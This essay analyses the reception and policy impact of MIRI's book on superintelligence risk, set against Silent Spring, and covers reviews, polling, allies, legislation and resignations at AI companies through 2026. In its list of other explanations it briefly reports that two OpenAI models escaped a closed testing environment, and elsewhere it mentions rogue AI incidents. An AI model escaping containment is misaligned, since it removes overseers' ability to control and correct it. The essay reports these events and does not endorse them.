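Readers knew Carson as a nature writer with no obvious part in the pesticide business. Transformer's reviewer recounts how Yudkowsky's early writing, by contrast, drew people towards building AI. Greg Brockman read him avidly and went on to co-found OpenAI. Yudkowsky also introduced two of DeepMind's founders to their first major backer, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has credited him with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AI. This history doesn't make his argument wrong, but it suggests that a vivid account of superintelligence can attract people to building it as well as frighten them away, a risk Carson did not run in writing about DDT.

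The same reviewer found the prose painful and "unbearably smug", with flourishes from fantasy novels. Yudkowsky and Soares spend five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl but do not properly explain technical terms such as model distillation. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared reading the book to spending time with extremely annoying students. Shlegeris enjoyed the writing throughout, though he is a great fan of Yudkowsky's fiction.

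Several reviewers were much warmer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the book the best long explanation of why everyone would die, and wanted only to add "probably" before "dies". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, read a draft and wrote an endorsement urging everyone who cares about the future to read the book and debate it. Kelsey Piper's review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, was subtitled "The scariest book of the year". Piper held that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. That is a sensible standard for deciding what to believe, but a campaign also needs strangers to finish the book and recommend it.

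Most of these people had followed the debate for years, so their taste is a poor guide to the public's. Collier and Shlegeris both admit that they cannot predict how newcomers will react. One commenter on Piper's review, who had read Yudkowsky for almost twenty years, would rather send friends her account of the book, expecting them to find "straight Yud" off-putting.

Shlegeris had similar doubts, expecting both authors to be less likeable and persuasive in unscripted interviews than on the page. He thought they sometimes came across to machine-learning researchers as blowhards. He had also worried that the book would take away the chance for somebody more reasonable to write one and go on tour. Reading it reassured him somewhat, because he found it hard to imagine anyone writing a much better one.

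Complaints about the prose are a fairly minor mark against the book, since informed readers disagree so much about its quality. The choice of messenger is more a weakness of the strategy than of the book. Television had helped Carson's cause, while MIRI's launch relied on interviews with two authors who call themselves "nerds to our bones" in the supplement and say that writing a popular book took them well outside their comfort zone.

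### Allies

When Carson wrote, conservation groups already had members and money, and some of them later fought DDT in court. Montrie's *The Myth of Silent Spring* traces American environmental protest back to the nineteenth century, when people used labour unions, sportsmen's clubs, ethnic organisations and community groups to resist the effects of industry. The New Republic's *The Problem With Silent Spring Environmentalism* similarly criticises a history of the movement for giving too much space to famous figures like Carson. If these accounts are right, her book owed more of its influence to organised groups than is popularly believed, and we should expect a book with less organised support to have less influence.

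AI safety has some campaigners, but many of its best-informed supporters work for the companies that MIRI wants to stop. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that researchers inside the leading companies have won computing power for work on alignment. Others fear that the companies use this work as cover while they build more powerful models. Felix de Simone, an organising director at the campaign group PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy and learned from climate campaigning that "we shouldn't trust industry". Carson's supporters had less reason to argue about whether to trust industry, since the chemical companies attacked her before *Silent Spring* was out.

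Many people outside the field might still join a campaign. AI Impacts pointed to polls in which the public doubted that AI would be good for society and supported some regulation. It advised the movement to seek allies in both political parties and among people culturally unlike its current members, and to avoid taking positions on unrelated issues. American environmentalists had allied themselves mainly with Democrats, and environmental legislation became harder to pass.

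Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that such a coalition would serve the purpose. Most support for regulating AI does not come from arguments about losing control of it, so a successful movement would probably have to draw on fear of unemployment, environmental concerns, dislike of technology companies and anger about inequality. Such a coalition could grow large without wanting a halt, because its members might be satisfied with retraining schemes or cleaner data centres.

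Other critics would at least change the opening message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings since the launch of ChatGPT have made the public more interested in regulation, and argues that people react badly to messages about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, calls extinction the field's least mobilising message and recommends starting with concrete harms close to people's lives. Some critics of the AI industry go further and say that talk of extinction distracts from people AI is already harming.

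In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that job loss and AI-assisted bioterrorism are real problems, but object to leading with them. Besides MIRI's earlier points that audiences notice evasion and officials respond well to frankness, they argue that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the risk of extinction.

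The argument about deepfakes and bioterrorism is good and agrees with Leicht's worry about a coalition that wants something else. The charge of evasion applies only to people who hide what they think, so someone who cares about both unemployment and extinction can honestly start with unemployment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that showing where the issues overlap could win more support. Carson's example counts against MIRI's strategy here, because she drew on her readers' fear of nuclear fallout while still making it plain that her subject was pesticides.

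## What the book has changed so far

MIRI hoped its book would reach many people, make more of them worry about superintelligence, encourage prominent people to speak up, and so lead governments to halt development. The book found a large audience. By December 2026, worry about extinction had grown and many more people were discussing it openly, but there is little evidence that the book was a main cause. No government had adopted the halt.

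### Readers

*If Anyone Builds It* was number seven on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list dated 5 October 2025, and number eight on the hardcover list. MIRI (2025) reported in its December fundraising appeal that Yudkowsky and Soares's interviews, on programmes such as *The Ezra Klein Show*, had drawn millions of views. Newspapers reviewed the book widely, and *The New Yorker* and Audible both put it on their lists of the year's best. Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions were out by early 2026, with a Dutch one due that March. A bookseller listed a paperback of the British edition for 17 September.

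Sales are harder to judge, because MIRI gave no total in its appeal. MIRI did say that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book brought in, though it had never expected a profit. The book's rank doesn't help much, because it reflects a single week that included all the supporters' preorders. One MIRI employee mentioned monitoring universities that assign the book, but gave no number. The book still had some new readers after a year. Jeremy Williams, an environmental writer, reviewed it in November 2026 even though it had not been on Williams's list of AI books to read.

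### Public opinion

The most useful polls repeat the same question over time. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The figures below come from YouGov's large April 2023 survey, YouGov (2023) for November 2023, MarketingProfs for late 2024, and YouGov (2025).

| Survey | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
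|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

All five surveys came before the book. Concern fell after 2023, then rose by six points in the spring of 2025, when hardly anyone except MIRI's early readers had seen the text. Some of that rise may be noise, since the June survey had a margin of error of about four points. Still, any increase after the book came out could partly reflect a trend that started without it.

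YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from around September 2026, reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives went from 45 per cent to 44. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers another survey that month, in which 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. MIRI had sought support from both sides, and its supporters included Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. If the book were the main reason for the change, concern should probably have risen among conservatives as well.

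Other polls asked different questions, and their results vary too much to compare. In October 2025, a month after publication, 53 per cent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The following summer, only 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026), but opinion had not halved between the two polls. Even YouGov's repeated question has problems. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* thought it unclear whether people should consider the probability of extinction when they say how concerned they are.

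In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct and still ranked other issues higher. This is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on constituents pressuring politicians.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. In mid-September 2026, Public First asked Americans about pausing more advanced systems, and 48 per cent were in favour, while 31 per cent preferred to carry on. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported these figures, from a poll for Politico, in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released two weeks later, included the option of slowing down. Forty-seven per cent chose it, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate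 their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

These polls can't show a change in opinion since the book, because their questions differed and they all took place a year after it came out. The policies in the questions were also milder than what MIRI demands. Someone who supports stopping companies until safety tests are ready may not want an international body to count computer chips for decades.

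### People willing to speak

The silence that Soares described has eased since the book came out. Besides the early endorsers, MIRI's appeal listed the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the commentator Matt Yglesias and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Several members of Congress, whom MIRI did not name, had told it that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. MIRI's chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late November 2025. The book may have helped get him invited, but MIRI's policy researchers had also been building contacts with governments for some time.

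The Superintelligence Statement came out on 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon also signed.

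This statement was the most prominent public support for anything close to the halt. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, used the book's title to explain the danger in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But the Future of Life Institute, a separate group, organised it. The institute had already called for a six-month pause in March 2023, and would quite possibly have run a similar campaign without the book.

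A march on Washington has attracted far less support. On *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, people can pledge to march for an international ban if 100,000 others do the same. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged and 1,896 had asked to hear about future plans. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, by the page's designer, explains that nobody has to turn up until the target is met because small protests may achieve nothing. Pledging takes very little effort, so 1 per cent of the target is a poor result. It also supports MIRI's judgement in 2024 that grass-roots organising did not suit its strengths.

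A much more dramatic change came in the summer of 2026, from inside the AI companies. In July more than 1,100 of their employees signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, but a policy expert who had spoken to many of the signatories told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

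Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a statement by Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules. Politicians of both parties were now saying in public roughly what MIRI had heard from some of them in private.

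### Governments

Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to proposing the halt in Congress. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reported the idea on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

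The bill goes about as far as one country's law can, and Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would also require an agreement with China. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The report names employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters, but does not mention MIRI or the book.

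President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. In October 2026, Lawfare described his administration's own measure, a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Such testing may catch a dangerous product, but the framework lets companies keep building stronger models, which MIRI wants to stop. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence after Coxon's post, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Neither proposal was government policy.

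### What MIRI and its critics concluded

In December 2025 MIRI (2025) told its newsletter readers that "the mission is going well". It was more careful in its fundraising appeal, where it said it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. It noted that news coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence and that policymakers were more receptive than a year earlier, but added that nobody yet knew how much of this would lead to action. These are the impressions of an organisation that was asking for $6 million, though its staff were also best placed to notice a change in their own meetings.

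MIRI's 2025 fundraiser fell short of its target, but two large gifts afterwards more than made up the difference. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target. More than half of the donors were new, which suggests that MIRI had reached people beyond its existing supporters. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

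By the autumn of 2026, MIRI was announcing in an update that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It opened the update by linking that conversation to Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from AI executives and staff, and a series of rogue AI incidents, but not to the book.

Buck Shlegeris praised much of the book on publication but later concluded that it had not affected public views of AI risk much compared with *AI 2027*, the scenario that Vice President Vance had read. He was not confident about this and admitted that he had recently been angry with Yudkowsky. But a MIRI employee who was defending the book agreed that *AI 2027* had had more visible impact so far. This concession carries some weight because the employee had good reason to resist it. The employee expected the book to do better in the long run, as people continued to buy it and universities assigned it. There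 is also better evidence that Vance read *AI 2027* than that members of Congress read the book, since MIRI has not named them.

### Other explanations

Several other things happened in the same period that could have made people more worried about AI:

- Models became more capable and harder to contain. The July letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment.
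- Workers became more afraid for their jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of employed Americans who were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21 per cent in April 2025 to 30 per cent in March 2026. Gallup (2026) also recorded growing concern about job losses.
- Families and states sued over harm from chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, as Tech Policy Press reported, though the later suits came after the September polls.
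- Data centres became unpopular. Lichtenberg cites trackers that show opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, and a survey in which 77 per cent of people worried about electricity bills.
- Current and former Anthropic staff issued their warnings in September 2026, just before most of the polls that show high concern.

Not all of these causes fit every change. Fear of unemployment, for instance, cannot easily explain the spring of 2025, when concern about extinction rose while fewer workers than the year before expected AI to cut jobs in their industry. But together the causes could account for most of what happened in 2026, and Lichtenberg explains the reaction to Coxon without mentioning the book. One of his explanations is an "availability cascade", in which a claim, whether true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it.

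Lichtenberg's figures also allow a rough test of whether the book had prepared the public. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post warning about safety drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a similar warning in February 2026, five months after the book came out, and drew about 1 million views in two days. If the book had made the public much readier to listen, Sharma's warning should have drawn more views than that. The comparison is crude because the two differed in fame and the counts cover different lengths of time, but it is consistent with the important changes coming later in 2026.

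One percentage point of American adults is more than two and a half million people, and few bestsellers reach that many readers. If the book moved national polls, it did so mostly through people who never read it but heard its argument from a journalist, a politician or a podcast. MIRI always planned for the book to have this indirect influence, but it is very hard to trace.

The book probably helped most by making its authors easy to find when the news broke. A week after Coxon resigned, the news site Zeteo published Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) and introduced him as the co-author of a bestseller. Duleba had expected lasting material to work this way. On this account, the book gave MIRI a larger part in the public argument of 2026, though it did not start that argument.

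Researchers could get better evidence by showing an excerpt to a random half of a sample and something unrelated to the rest, then questioning everyone again a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasted. They could also ask readers what they believed before reading the book and what they did afterwards. Because the translations came out at different times, researchers could check polls in those countries for a shift after each one. For officials, the best evidence would be speeches, letters or interviews in which they name the book as a reason for acting. MIRI's appeal cited no experiment or reader survey, and in December 2025 MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked.

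### Silent Spring at the same age

*If Anyone Builds It* had been out for less than 15 months in early December 2026. *Silent Spring* reached the same point in December 1963. By then Kennedy and his science advisers had publicly credited Carson, but Congress had not yet amended the pesticide law, and the DDT order came more than eight years later.

The lack of a halt is therefore weak evidence that MIRI's book has failed. The difference in official recognition matters more, because the members of Congress who credited MIRI's book did so privately.
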